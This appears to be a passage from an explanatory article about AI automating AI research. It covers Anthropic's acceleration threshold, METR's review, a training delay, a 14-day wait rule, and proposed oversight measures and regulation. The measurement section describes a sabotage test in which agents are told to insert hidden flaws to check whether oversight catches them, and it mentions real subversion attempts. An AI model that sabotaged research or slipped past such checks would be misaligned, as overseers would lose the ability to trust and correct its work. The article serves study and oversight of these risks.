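In its next report, in August, Anthropic estimated that AI sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company was comparing its pace of research with what it would be without AI. The policy's threshold also requires progress to be twice as fast as in the past.

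In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, Cotra reports. The same week, METR published its review of the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold by then. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that they had crossed it.

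These positions are closer than they seem. If METR's main estimate for October, 1.9 times the earlier pace, is the middle of the distribution, its interval implies roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. A company that declares a crossing only when it is more likely than not would wait, while one that treats the threshold as an early warning would act, because a 40% chance of having crossed it is high.

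Acting on the 40% seems better, because the policy covers a pace that Anthropic only expects and requires only a plausible link to automation. A threshold that requires near certainty also gives poor early warning when measurements take months. Still, the case that the policy's threshold was crossed by July 15 is weaker than the case that it was crossed by October, because models that appeared after July raised the estimate.

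The dispute also shows how much a voluntary threshold depends on its wording. Anthropic revised this one in April and again on July 8, a week before the date for which the August report assessed its models. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and the revisions may have made it more sensible. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision was meant to clarify the threshold or to suit the company, because the company writes the rule, holds the data and decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

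Outside review helps, though its terms vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but made no redactions. For the two assessments published in November, METR had much more data and could say publicly that Anthropic had removed information. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should demand the full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

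### A six-week delay and a 14-day wait

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It would use the time to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

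*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, 2026) models a six-week training delay and estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect can be this small because research continues during the delay and other companies keep training their own models. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a run that starts six weeks late can use algorithms that are about 13% more efficient.

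The delay will therefore reduce risk mainly through what Anthropic does with the six weeks. If Anthropic fixes a security weakness that would have let a thief steal the next model, the benefit could be large, even though dangerous capabilities will arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. The delay is also good evidence that people at a frontier company can still postpone a major training run without waiting for a disaster.

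Amodei announced an experiment that affects the loop more directly. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait adds about 8% to a six-month turn of the loop, but 50% to a four-week one. It also gives Anthropic two weeks to find flaws in the model before they can spread through that research. The rule doesn't cover safety research, which could get a small head start.

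Two weeks is too short to find problems that appear only after months of use. The rule would also be easy to drop if a rival moved ahead, because Anthropic describes it as an experiment. But the rule is much easier to apply than the threshold, because it doesn't require estimating the loop gain or agreeing on whether progress has doubled.

### What outsiders could track

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of AI R&D automation and its effects. The table groups some of them by the risk they would help reveal.

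| Risk | What to measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance | May require new training runs |
| Nominal approval | Time researchers spend on oversight, and defects in AI work at each level of oversight | Many defects come to light late |
| Inherited flaws | Share of deliberate sabotage that oversight systems catch in tests, and real attempts at subversion | Tests may not resemble real sabotage |
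| Safety falling behind | AI's effect on the productivity of safety and capabilities teams | Staff misjudge their own productivity |

A company could start by listing what its agents may do without human approval. The list would take little work to compile, and an addition to it would show that people had given up a decision. It wouldn't show whether people check the remaining decisions carefully, so the company would also need the defect figures. Chan and colleagues say it would be especially worrying if defects and AI's role in high-stakes decisions increased at the same time.

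The deliberate sabotage test is the most direct measure of oversight. A laboratory tells an agent to insert a hidden flaw into an experiment, then records whether the laboratory's normal checks catch it. If the checks catch 95 out of 100 flaws when agents do a tenth of the work but only 70 when agents do most of it, human approval has become less useful, even if a person still approves every change. Chan and colleagues caution that the test doesn't measure how often agents would attempt sabotage without instructions.

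Companies already publish some related figures, such as productivity and how often people intervene. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed levels at which these figures would trigger limits on automation. Without such levels, a company can keep reporting worsening oversight without changing what it does.

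GovAI's September paper recommends that governments consider requiring standard reports from frontier developers, because companies use the most advanced systems internally before the public sees them. Existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify what to report. The reports would include how a company divides its research spending among people, experiments and AI researchers. This figure is among those missing from current estimates of the loop gain, so the reports could help outsiders judge both how safe the loop is and whether it is close to sustaining itself.

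Because some of these figures would help competitors, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report them confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry. GovAI also suggests placing independent auditors inside companies, as some regulators do with banks and nuclear plants. An auditor could check whether reviewers have time to understand what they approve, since a company-wide average might hide cases where they don't.

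GovAI's stronger proposals would let governments slow the loop. Governments could limit how far AI capabilities may advance within a given period, require adequate monitoring before a company expands automated research, or develop ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. Countries could also prepare ways to verify that others are complying with an agreement to slow down.

Such powers also have risks. GovAI warns that a government could use badly designed rules to hold back every company except a favoured one, and that delay would postpone medical and other benefits. Reporting and auditing have smaller downsides and would supply evidence on whether stronger limits are necessary. But a government that waits for clear evidence before preparing those limits may be too late, because companies could release several generations of models while it writes rules and builds ways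 to enforce them.
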